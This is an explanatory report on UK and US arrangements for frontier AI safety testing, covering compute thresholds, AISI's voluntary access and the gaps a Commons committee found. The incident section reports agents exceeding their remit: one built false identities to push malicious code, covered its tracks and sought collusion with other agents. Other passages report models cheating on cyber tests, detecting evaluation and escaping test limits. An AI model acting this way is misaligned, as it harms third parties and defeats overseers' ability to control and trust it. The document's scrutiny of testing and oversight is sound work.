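# How states organise frontier AI safety: government capacity and independent evaluation

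## Who sets standards, who tests and who decides

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build these models and test their own before release. The skills that make a model useful to a programmer can also help an attacker break into a network. Governments also worry that models could assist with biological and chemical weapons or act against instructions. Several states have therefore decided that someone other than the developer should examine the models. That decision leaves open who should do this, how, and what happens if the findings are bad.

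Some governments employ their own scientists to test models, some rely on private organisations, and most do a little of both. Powers to act on the results are less common. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reviews the rules of twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the European Union. Almost none of the evaluation bodies it found had the power to act on their own findings, and only 22 percent of the provisions it mapped were in binding law.

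### From training run to release

A model's training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A common rule of thumb estimates this total by multiplying the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) by the number of training tokens (words and fragments of words), then by six. A model with 300 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens would need about 6 × (3 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³), or 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

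Before anyone tests the model, someone has to decide whether the rules cover it. EU law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, while California's statute starts at 10²⁶, so our model falls under the EU rules but not California's. An official decision to place a particular model in such a class is called a designation.

Someone then chooses which tests to run. Kore and Dhawan's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes* describes four types: automated tests over many tasks; red-teaming, in which experts try to provoke harmful behaviour; uplift studies, which measure how much better people do at a dangerous task with the model's help; and trials of agents, which are models that act with some autonomy. The choice matters because a developer that tests only for risks involving pathogens will learn nothing about its model's ability to break into computers.

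Who runs the tests is a separate decision. The developer has the model and the staff to test it, but also an interest in a good result. An outside evaluator has less of that interest but needs someone to give it access to the model, preferably weeks before release and with the safeguards switched off, because a model that refuses a request may still be able to carry it out.

If a model breaks into a simulated company network in six out of ten test attempts, whether that is alarming depends on how well defended the network was and what older models could already do. Unless someone sets a threshold for concern in advance, people will have to argue about it afterwards. At present, large developers mostly set their own thresholds in safety frameworks, which are their written plans for identifying and responding to severe risks.

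The last step is to act on the findings. An authority might delay the release, demand stronger safeguards, restrict who may buy the model, or only phone the company. A trigger is a rule that ties a defined finding to a defined action. Where no trigger exists, the finding goes into a report and the developer decides what to do. The state could also step in much earlier. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) raises the possibility that governments will one day require approval before a frontier training run begins.

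### The bodies that can take these decisions

A standards body writes technical specifications and test methods, which firms usually adopt voluntarily. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) does this in the United States. Its natural role in testing a frontier AI model is to specify how to run a test so that two laboratories get comparable results.

A testing institute is a state body that evaluates frontier models without regulating them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is the best-known example. It can tell ministers and a model's developer what the model did in testing, but it does not certify any model as safe.

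A regulator can impose duties, demand information and punish breaches. One example is the EU's AI Office, which applies the AI Act to general-purpose models. Kore and Dhawan note that the EU put its AI safety unit inside this office, so the same body handles testing and enforcement. Most other places separate testing from enforcement.

Security agencies focus on threats. The US National Security Agency collects foreign intelligence and protects government systems. Such an agency is well placed to judge whether a model's attack is new or whether hostile states can already carry it out without the model.

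A private evaluator is a non-governmental organisation that tests models or checks a developer's safety practices. METR, an American non-profit, does both. It can publish an opinion, subject to any terms agreed with the developer, but it cannot compel the developer to do anything.

### Capacity and independence

Political scientists use the term administrative capacity for the staff, money, expertise, information and legal powers that allow a public body to do its job. For testing AI models, it helps to divide this capacity into skill, access, speed and legal authority. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) uses a finer division, scoring countries on six indicators that include early warning and incident response, but four parts are enough to show that a body can be strong in one and very weak in another.

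Testing requires skilled people who can build a test, get the model to show its full ability, read the result correctly and keep the test from doing harm. Schwab and colleagues recount that in July 2026, AISI and two developers published accounts of agents that had acted without permission against real systems and people during capability tests. AISI counted nineteen such events in ten evaluation runs. People with these skills are expensive, and AI companies pay far more than governments do. Kore and Dhawan describe institutes trying to get around this gap with joint university appointments, sabbaticals from industry and rotating fellowships.

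A government body may have the skill to test AI models but no legal right to access them. AISI's early access to unreleased models depended on commitments that the then prime minister obtained from OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. Those commitments were weaker than a statutory right of access.

The opposite case, authority without technical skill, is common. Four in five of the governance actors that Schwab and colleagues mapped hold mandates older than general-purpose AI. These bodies supervise firms or platforms for other reasons, and may well have the power to fine a company but no staff who could test its model.

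Evaluations need to be fast, which is easy to overlook. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an accurate conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, because the developer keeps changing the model and the software around it. Even an excellent report is too late to inform the release decision if it arrives two months after release.

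Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, borrows three conditions of accountability from the political scientist Mark Bovens: someone can observe the conduct, someone can demand a justification for it, and someone can impose consequences. Rost finds all three in the US Food and Drug Administration's regulation of medical devices, where officials can order a recall or withdraw permission to sell. A testing institute without powers can observe conduct and perhaps ask for some justification, but it cannot impose consequences.

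Independence also has two forms, independence from developers and independence from politicians. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows that an evaluator can have extensive access without being fully independent of the developer. METR's staff saw a great deal of internal material and freely published their top-level conclusions about risk. However, Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help rival developers. METR had kept the right to disclose the removal, which has some value, but readers still cannot check the conclusions against that evidence.

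A state institute need not accept that sort of editing, but a minister can change its remit. In February 2025 the British technology secretary announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute and would not cover bias or freedom of speech. The narrower remit may be sensible, but it came from a politician, and it changed what the institute looks for without changing its skill or access.

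### Classing models by compute or by capability

The two main ways to decide which models deserve attention are compute thresholds and capability thresholds. A compute threshold is a legal cut-off based on the number of operations used to train a model, and a capability threshold is a cut-off based on what the model can do in tests. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) observes that developers' safety frameworks use capability thresholds, while regulators have used compute as a proxy for capability.

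The proxy has advantages. A developer can calculate the number before training, as we did above, so it knows its duties in advance. Officials can apply the rule without a laboratory, and a high threshold exempts most firms.

A threshold set in computing operations becomes outdated because better algorithms achieve the same ability with less computation. *The Closing Window* (2026) gives estimates of the yearly reduction that range from a factor of 3 to a factor of 60. If the computation needed falls by a factor of *g* each year, a threshold that starts at *T* must fall to *T*/*g*ᵗ after *t* years to keep covering models of the same ability. At *g* = 3, it must fall tenfold in about two years and one month. At *g* = 60, the same drop takes less than seven months, and few legislatures amend a statute that often.

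On 4 December 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Many used "considerably less", according to the passage quoted in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). The count includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model improves by trial and reward. A commenter on the Shortform points out that the largest Claude models may well exceed 10²⁶. Even so, a rule based only on that threshold would miss models as capable as older ones that it would have caught.

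According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that the threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs of training compute had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, outside regulation. Since June 2026 the company has proposed a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers. McCandlish conceded that this might cover more of Anthropic's models than of most competitors', since the company believes that it trains more efficiently than they do. Another practical difficulty is that laboratories generally keep their compute figures secret, and outsiders had been overestimating them.

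A lower threshold brings the opposite error of covering too many companies. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, wrote in October 2026 that a draft federal bill with a threshold of 10²⁵ operations would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). At the end of November he added that the costs would fall on smaller developers and favour richer laboratories. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* notes that leading models use roughly 10²⁷ operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold. Anthropic's disclosure, four days after Sacks's November remarks, weakens that comparison, because most of that year's Claude models exceeded 10²⁵ by less than a factor of ten. The concern about small firms remains, because computing is getting cheaper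 and ordinary companies will in time train models of that size.

Some ways of making a model more capable also add little to its count of training operations. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists several, such as refining a smaller existing model, reusing parts of others, and letting the finished model compute for longer on each question. In Ansari's illustration, an ability that takes 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10²⁴ in one that makes many attempts. Software that gives a model tools and a lasting memory can also add ability with no extra training. The first stage of training does not fully determine ability either. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that three successive Claude Sonnet models were almost equal in how well they predicted text after that stage, yet scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's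 own index of capability.

Testing directly for a dangerous ability gives a result only after the developer has a finished model, which it may already be using internally. The result also depends on the tester. If a tester fails to draw out an ability, the model may lack it or the tester may not have found the right approach. Developers can also train a model on the questions of a known test. Worse, Rost notes that recent models detect when they are being evaluated and adjust their behaviour, and that full access to a model's internals and training logs does not solve this. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that the abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they grow.

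Ansari seems right that compute remains useful as a first filter but cannot be the only basis for a system of rules. It can help officials choose which models to examine, but they need testing to find out what those models can do, so the system depends a good deal on the testers.

### Inside government or outside it

The main argument for government testers is that they can have access to classified knowledge. To judge whether a model's advice on making a nerve agent is dangerous, a tester must know which steps most people who try would fail at, and states classify that knowledge for good reason. Government testers also answer, through ministers, to a parliament or congress, and they do not depend on developers for income. If a finding is grave enough to justify stopping a product, many people would want a public official to have made it.

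Brundage and colleagues argue for private auditors who would check a developer's practices and claims as well as its models, partly so that society need not rely entirely on governments for "technical expertise, capacity, and agility". Private organisations can hire faster than governments, and several can examine the same company and disagree in public. They also do not work for a minister who may be seeking investment from that company.

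Outside assessors depend on developers for access. Brundage and colleagues report that they usually get it through individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. Anthropic has made a more generous offer in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It plans to embed evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. The company would still control that access and could narrow it.

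Some proposals divide the work. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes an approach in which developers, who hold much of the expertise, design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence for them, while public bodies verify the claims. The paper presents this as a way to learn under what it calls an evidence dilemma, in which rules made too early may entrench bad policy and rules made too late may leave people exposed. Brundage and colleagues, who make a detailed case for private auditing, want an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, but they would still give government final approval of standards. It remains disputed who should do the testing, and whether a state that no longer tests for itself could tell a good audit from a poor one.

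Four questions help clarify how a country divides responsibility for frontier AI safety. Who has access to the model before release, and can the developer withdraw that access? Who judges whether a result is dangerous? Who can act on that judgement, and are they required to? Who reviews the evaluators' work?

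## United Kingdom: a state testing institute without legal powers

The British government set up AISI in November 2023, the month it hosted the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The institute began as a directorate, or internal division, of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Ministers could therefore create it without an act of Parliament, and it could start hiring at once. For the same reason, it has no powers of its own. No statute sets out what AISI must test, which companies must cooperate, or what happens after a bad result.

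AISI's budget is about £66 million a year, and Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, repeats Bloomberg's description of it as the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world. Britain is therefore a good place to see how far a public tester can get with skill and funding but no legal power to compel cooperation.

### Building the institute

The AI Security Institute grew quickly, according to *Updates on AISI's work*, its running list of publications. It hired 23 researchers between October 2023 and February 2024, by which time it had begun testing models before release. By May 2024 it had more than 30 technical staff and had announced an office in San Francisco, close to the companies whose models it tests. It now says it has more than 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and tells applicants that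 its unusual structure lets it "operate like a startup" within government.

AISI pays technical specialists an allowance on top of their civil-service salary, but it still cannot match AI companies' pay. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) nevertheless credits it with bringing top technical people into government, and points to the Civil Service Commission's arrangements for urgent and specialist recruitment. Public service and early access to unreleased models presumably make up for some of the difference in pay. If so, losing that access would hurt recruitment as well as testing.

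AISI's staff also build testing software. In April 2024 AISI released Inspect, a free framework for testing language models. An evaluator supplies the tasks, the tools the model may use and a way to score the answers, and Inspect runs the test and records what the model did. Because the test exists as code, another laboratory can run it on a different model and compare the results. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use Inspect, including some in the United States. In June 2026 the AI Security Institute published more of its testing software, with a guide for organisations that want to build their own version of AISI.

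The department appears to have seen the February 2025 name change as less significant than outsiders did. A minister told the Commons that month that the new name better reflected priorities the team had "always focused on", and that other DSIT programmes dealt with bias and discrimination (Parallel Parliament, 2025). The institute was to concentrate on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and to work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory.

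### A test before release, step by step

Testing a new model before release starts with an agreement between the developer and AISI, because the developer has no duty to contact the institute. Some of these agreements are formal, such as the new research memorandum AISI signed with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and the partnership with Microsoft it announced in May 2026. AISI describes others, including its work with Anthropic and OpenAI on model security, as voluntary collaborations.

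The AI Security Institute chooses which models to test by their expected capability. In October 2024 it said it had concentrated on systems likely to match or surpass the best existing models in general ability. It has no legal threshold to apply, so it has more freedom than a regulator with a compute cut-off, but it can only choose among models that developers are willing to show it.

The developer then gives AISI's staff access to the model. Companies normally use classifiers, which are filters that detect and block dangerous requests. As a trusted partner, AISI can have the cyber classifiers switched off.

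The tests range from large sets of automatically scored questions to exercises lasting many hours. In a cyber range, for example, an AI agent tries to reach protected data on a simulated company network. Staff repeat the exercise many times because the agent may succeed once by luck or fail once because of an early mistake.

AISI has shown that an agent's measured ability changes when testers raise the limit on how much computing it may use, so a low limit can make a dangerous model look safe. In July 2026 it also reported that models had cheated in every one of its cyber capability evaluations. A score alone does not show whether an agent broke into the network or just found the answer file, so staff read transcripts of what the agents did, using software to help because the transcripts are so long.

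AISI reports its findings privately to the developer, so the company has time to fix weaknesses before attackers learn of them. The findings don't oblige the developer to act. It may strengthen a safeguard, delay the release, or disagree with the testers and proceed with it. AISI can brief ministers, but they also have no specific power to hold back a frontier model.

After testing a model, AISI does not always publish its results. The trade association techUK (2024) explained that the institute would not disclose detailed results and methods because it feared people would use them to manipulate the tests. It has since become more open. In November and December 2024, it and its American counterpart published joint evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Both reports informed the public, but they came out after the models had gone on sale, too late for outsiders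 to influence the release.

### What the testing has produced

DSIT's annual report for 2025–26, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite it, credits AISI with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities through its evaluations before release. This is the best available evidence that private reporting finds flaws the developers had missed. But the count does not show how serious the flaws were, how many the companies fixed in time, or whether any release would otherwise have gone worse.

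AISI's research is easier to judge because it is published. Its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, in December 2025, drew on two years of evaluations. A large study of how conversational AI persuades people appeared in *Science* the same month. By February 2026, its Alignment Project, which funds outside research on making AI systems act as intended, had chosen 60 projects and raised £27 million with its partners. In 2026, AISI also estimated that openly downloadable models were four to seven months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks.

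Some of this work goes well beyond testing finished models. In July 2026 an AISI team described attacks it had carried out, as an exercise, on the systems AI companies use to monitor their own models internally. Few governments could do this even with a legal right to. AISI needed the companies' consent and trust, and both proved less secure than one would expect from the list of achievements.

### Access that others can withdraw

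In May 2024 a committee of MPs found that AISI had been unable to get some developers' models for pre-release testing. According to Rowe in *MPs on AI*, this went against the agreement reached at Bletchley Park six months before. The committee asked the next government to name any developer that refused access. In a statement carried by Wired-Gov, it also urged that government to be ready to legislate quickly if regulators turned out to lack the powers they needed.

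Labour won the election that July and planned a law. According to the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, the media at the time expected a bill that would make the companies' voluntary safety commitments binding and turn AISI into an arm's-length body, a public organisation with some formal distance from ministers. The first change would have made AISI less dependent on developers and the second would have made it less dependent on politicians, but neither has become law.

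On 24 September 2026, Sophia Cai and Joseph Bambridge reported in Politico that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until US agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cyber security. A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day. A senior American official told Politico that the administration wanted to secure US systems before partners received the models, and said that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model".

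If the policy was that the US goes first, it had still allowed AISI a good deal of early testing, including joint work with the Americans. But such a rule can exclude AISI from testing before release, because that testing has to fit into a few weeks, and if American agencies use those weeks, AISI can test only after the launch. Stan reports that Anthropic had already released its Mythos 5.1 model to a set of US organisations without giving it to AISI, as AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model.

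AISI was not cut off altogether. On 28 September it published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, although it may have done that work before the request. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision. Reuters, whose story on the reversal ran in the Straits Times as *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), asked the companies and Trump's representatives for comment but got no immediate reply. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days between the first report and the restoration of access.

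AISI had done nothing to cause the interruption, which lasted only seventeen days, and there is no sign that the companies had a quarrel with it. Every large developer it depends on for early access is American. Even if the episode was a misunderstanding between allies that diplomacy resolved, a request from the US government, with no publicly known legal order, was enough for at least one developer to hold a model back.

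### When the tests reached real people

AISI had meanwhile caused a security incident of its own. On the morning of 28 July 2026, its security staff noticed data leaving a testing machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. According to the AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026), staff had been comparing an old cyber range with a new one, using seven models and 122 runs in total. They had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. They had also given the agents open internet access, reasoning that a human attacker would have it.

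In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several false identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the change. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. A human reviewer rejected the code. One agent left messages on GitHub, which hosted the project, offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge. Later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

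Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions that AISI counted, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs (about 21 percent), and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35 (about 3 percent). The remaining five models took none in 44 runs. These percentages are a weak guide to how the models would behave elsewhere because the runs were not independent. Later agents picked up what an earlier one had left, and AISI traced most of the 19 actions to one sustained line of activity.

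The testers contributed to what happened. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions implied that the challenge could not be solved within the rules, and agents seem more likely to break rules when a task looks impossible. The mistake cannot be the whole explanation, because some agents did the same with correct instructions. According to Out-Law's summary of AISI's technical report, nobody had explicitly told the agents what they were prohibited from doing on the internet. AISI had previously thought such instructions unnecessary for models with alignment training, which is meant to make a model act as its developers intend.

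The evaluation was less controlled than AISI's description of it as "controlled" suggests. The behaviour began on 25 July and went unnoticed for three days. General network security caught it because nobody had built a monitor to watch the runs. AISI had already published warning signs. In April it described an agent that worked out, from inside a supposedly sealed environment, which organisation was testing it, and on 21 July it published an article on cheating in its cyber tests. AISI admits that it did not revisit its judgement about internet access quickly enough as models improved.

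It reacted well once it knew. Staff stopped the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert, and AISI informed GitHub and the other people affected before it published its account in early August. It found no evidence of real-world harm. It also paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and, as the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes, resumed most testing at the end of September after making three changes with help from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency:

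- Evaluators must now justify internet access for each test, where previously they granted it by default, and the cyber ranges have finer controls on what an agent can reach.
- Monitoring runs during the evaluation and can block an action that falls outside the task.
- Staff design tests on the assumption that a capable model may exceed its remit, and check that the intended solution works.

A further analysis on 23 October, the AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), looked at why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did. It started from the sensible rule that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. Anthropic conducted a separate analysis.

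The incident also shows how little outside supervision a public tester has. AISI found the problem, investigated it, chose the remedies and decided when it was safe to start again. The NCSC gave expert help, but it is part of the same government. In August, AISI said that it intended to have METR carry out an independent review and that the two were still settling the scope. This is better than no review, but negotiating the scope gives AISI the same advantage that developers have over their assessors. An incident at a nuclear plant or a high-security biological laboratory would bring in a statutory inspector with a right of entry, but no inspector has that role for AI evaluations, even though the most useful evaluations involve the most capable models with their protections removed.

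### The ten gaps

On 18 November 2026 the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which is cross-party, published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report that lists many gaps in British law. It came out five weeks after a hearing at which former OpenAI and Anthropic employees described the safety concerns that had led them to leave. Representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind then answered questions, followed by AISI and senior officials, according to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

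The MPs praised AISI as an internationally recognised centre of expertise. They also pointed out that it is not a regulator, and that voluntary cooperation cannot guarantee access to new models, disclosure of incidents, or action when public and company assessments differ. They found ten gaps:

1. Nobody has defined which harms and levels of risk are acceptable.
2. No public body has a statutory power to obtain a model.
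3. Nobody independently verifies developers' safety claims.
4. Controls on training, containment and the use of models inside a company before release are insufficient.
5. Developers need not produce evidence of safety before release.
6. Developers need not report incidents.
7. No authority has the power to restrict or halt deployment.
8. Safeguards are too weak for releases that nobody can reverse.
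9. Rules on liability and redress are inadequate.
10. Whistleblowers have too little protection.

The most familiar of these is AISI's lack of a legal right to access models. Such a right would have helped in 2024, when the obstacle was developers' reluctance, but would have helped less in September 2026. The committee itself notes that most of the advanced models come from firms based in the United States and China, beyond Britain's jurisdiction. Parliament could make access a condition of selling a model in Britain, and most developers would probably comply to keep selling there. But a company facing both that condition and a conflicting request from the White House might delay its British launch, and AISI would still see the model after the Americans.

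Independent verification requires different methods from AISI's usual work, such as giving a model a cyber challenge. To check a developer's claim that it monitors every internal use of a powerful model, an examiner would need access to the company's logs, its staff and perhaps its source code. AISI's attacks on company monitors come close to such a check, but only where a company has invited them. The fourth gap makes verification more urgent, because a model can do damage from inside the company before there is any release to examine.

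The power to stop a release is the largest step, and officials could not use it sensibly until someone had filled the first gap. The committee wants the government, informed by researchers and accountable to Parliament, to decide how much risk is acceptable. Under such a system, AISI could supply the findings and a minister or regulator could make the order. The committee recognises in its eighth gap that an order cannot recall a model once its developer has published the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone can copy them.

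The committee makes recommendations on each gap and doubts that any one kind of law will be enough. It suggests that Britain may need five approaches together:

- targeted legislation and regulation for known risks,
- a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm,
- a framework of digital rights with remedies,
- criminal penalties for using models to cause harm,
- an international convention on AI safety.

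It asks the government for a strategy showing how existing and new laws would fit together. It has also called for evidence on how Britain could secure a global convention in 2027, when it chairs the G20 group of large economies.

### The case for leaving it voluntary

AISI has not asked for these powers. On 12 October, five weeks before the committee reported, the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) stated that the institute was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". AISI proposed to work with companies and other technical bodies, including the NIST centre in the United States, on practices and controls that could later inform formal standards. Daws (2026), in *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*, presents the plan as guidance on weaknesses that appear while companies train and evaluate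 models. The institute argues that capabilities have outpaced several existing practices and that risks now emerge earlier, during development. Officials do not normally campaign for powers that their ministers have not proposed, so the statement may reflect government policy as much as AISI's preference.

There is still a serious argument for keeping AISI's access voluntary. Companies now give it more than most statutes would secure. A law can require a company to hand over a model, but it is much harder to require its engineers to explain why the model keeps failing a test, or to make the company invite AISI to attack its internal monitoring. If AISI could impose penalties, companies would have reason to send lawyers, answer only the questions put to them and treat every disclosure as possible evidence. Britain is also a middling market for these firms, and a developer that found British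 testing burdensome could release its models there last.

Separating the tester from the regulator would ease the problem but not remove it, because developers would still know that a candid remark to AISI might soon reach the regulator. Parliament could limit how AISI shares what it learns, but the regulator would then know less than the testers.

However, the cooperation that compulsion might endanger has already failed twice, in 2024 and in September 2026, when companies faced no compulsion. A company that wants to stay on good terms can also cooperate in easy cases and decline in hard ones, where the public interest is greatest. A narrow reserve power to obtain a model before release, used only after a refusal, seems to me too modest to destroy a good working relationship.

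A power to stop a release is harder to justify, because a mistaken order would cost a company a great deal and would probably end the informal exchange.

Alternatively, Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI could depend less on early access. It could set requirements for private British firms that test AI systems, with the national accreditation service certifying those that meet them, and it could lead research on how to verify claims about AI. They admit that setting requirements for firms would need a political decision to widen AISI's mandate. These roles would give AISI plenty of useful work if early access failed, but it still could not tell ministers what an unreleased model can do.

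Closer ties with industry also risk conflicts of interest. Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose that AISI develop its research with the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of ambitious science. On 4 September 2026 Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister about ARIA's chair, Matt Clifford. Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic and meant to keep his post at ARIA. In the letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), Onwurah called this "a clear conflict of interest" and asked what safeguards the government had put in place. ARIA does not test models for AISI, but Britain has a small pool of senior people in AI, so the same people are likely to work for both government and industry.

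### Where the government stands

In the letter, Onwurah also asked whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after OpenAI agents had escaped their test limits in July and hacked Hugging Face. The letter went to Kanishka Narayan, who now attends Cabinet as minister for AI and works across the Cabinet Office and a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. Ten days later, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) called for immediate action, mainly out of concern about discrimination, privacy and redress. The committee found that many regulators deal with some harms from AI, but no single body coordinates their work.

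Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that Britain would work towards principles and standards for developing the most capable systems securely and with appropriate transparency. AISI's best-practice plan is part of the response to that speech. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, cited reports in October that the government was preparing tougher security measures and a call for international regulation. MPs are examining whether the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would improve companies' safety testing and incident reporting.

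None of this yet gives AISI a right to see a model, or anyone a specific power to stop one. By convention the government replies to a select committee within two months, so its reply to *Guardrails for growth* is due in January 2027.

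## United States: a standards agency that tests and a security agency that designates

The US government, whose request interrupted AISI's early access in September 2026, splits its work on frontier models between two agencies. A small centre inside NIST, the standards agency, tests models under voluntary agreements with developers and publishes some of its findings. Since June 2026, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) has been responsible for deciding how good at hacking a model must be before the government asks to see it ahead of release. The threshold and the tests behind it are classified.

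Neither agency has the power to stop a release, but critics on both the left and the right argue that the system still works like a licence.

### One centre, three names

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the month of the Bletchley Park summit, and placed it in NIST. Like AISI, it was created by executive decision, and it still has no statute of its own, though bills in Congress would give it one. Donald Trump revoked Biden's 2023 order on AI on the day he returned to office in January 2025, but the institute survived.

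In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), complaining that national security had served as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The centre kept its voluntary agreements and its tests for dangerous capabilities. It is now also responsible for assessing foreign AI systems and resisting foreign rules that the US government considers unnecessary.

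The centre received its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in autumn 2026 as part of a wider change of vocabulary. By 30 September, NIST had renamed its old topic page on artificial intelligence *Super intelligence* (2017). The centre's list of tasks now uses "SI systems" in place of the 2025 list's "AI systems", but is otherwise almost unchanged.

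The centre's work has therefore changed much less than its name. It has always relied on developers to show it their unreleased models and has never been able to demand them. But its remit depends on whoever is commerce secretary, much as AISI's depends on British ministers.

### What the centre does

NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists six tasks, which in shortened form are to:

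- develop guidelines for measuring and improving the security of these systems, and help industry write voluntary standards;
- make voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security;
- assess what American and adversary systems can do, how widely people adopt foreign ones, and how the international competition stands;
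- look for security weaknesses and foreign influence in adversaries' systems, including backdoors;
- work on evaluations with the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the intelligence agencies;
- represent American interests abroad against burdensome foreign regulation, and help to secure US dominance of international standards.

The list combines standards work and testing with some trade promotion. These jobs can conflict. If the centre found that an American model was dangerous, it would give foreign regulators a reason to restrict that model, and its staff are supposed to guard against such restrictions.

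The centre's own evaluations concentrate on what it calls demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Because its role is limited to unclassified work, another body has to lead any test that depends on secret knowledge of weapons or attacks, although the centre's staff can coordinate with the intelligence agencies.

Anthropic and OpenAI signed testing agreements with the institute in August 2024, which gave it access to major new models before and after release. These agreements led to the joint British and American evaluations published later that year. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in 2026, so the centre now has them with most of the leading American developers.

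The centre has had little money for this work. Congress allowed the institute up to $10 million for the 2024 budget year, a small fraction of AISI's present budget. NIST's page on the centre gives neither a current budget nor a headcount. In June 2026 Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, told Politico that there had been "no hiring of experts that you need to do this work" because officials had been dismissive of the risks (remarks reprinted by PYMNTS). Khan was criticising political opponents, and his complaint was about the administration as a whole, but it is consistent with what is known of the centre's funding.

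Other parts of NIST also test AI. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes the AI Technology Evaluation, a programme launched in July. The programme will grade models in selected areas using data that only NIST holds, which will make it harder for developers to train on the questions.

### Testing a Chinese model

The centre needs no agreement to test open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The Chinese company Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, released one called GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and the centre has since announced that it has completed an assessment of it. Such tests can only happen after release, but evaluators can run the model on their own machines for as long as they like and publish the results without negotiating terms.

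In an evaluation published in September 2025, the centre tested three models from DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, and four American models on 19 benchmarks. Some of the benchmarks were public, and the centre had built others with universities and federal agencies. The performance gap was widest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the best American model solved over 20 percent more tasks than the best DeepSeek model. The centre also found that one of the American models cost about a third less to run for similar performance.

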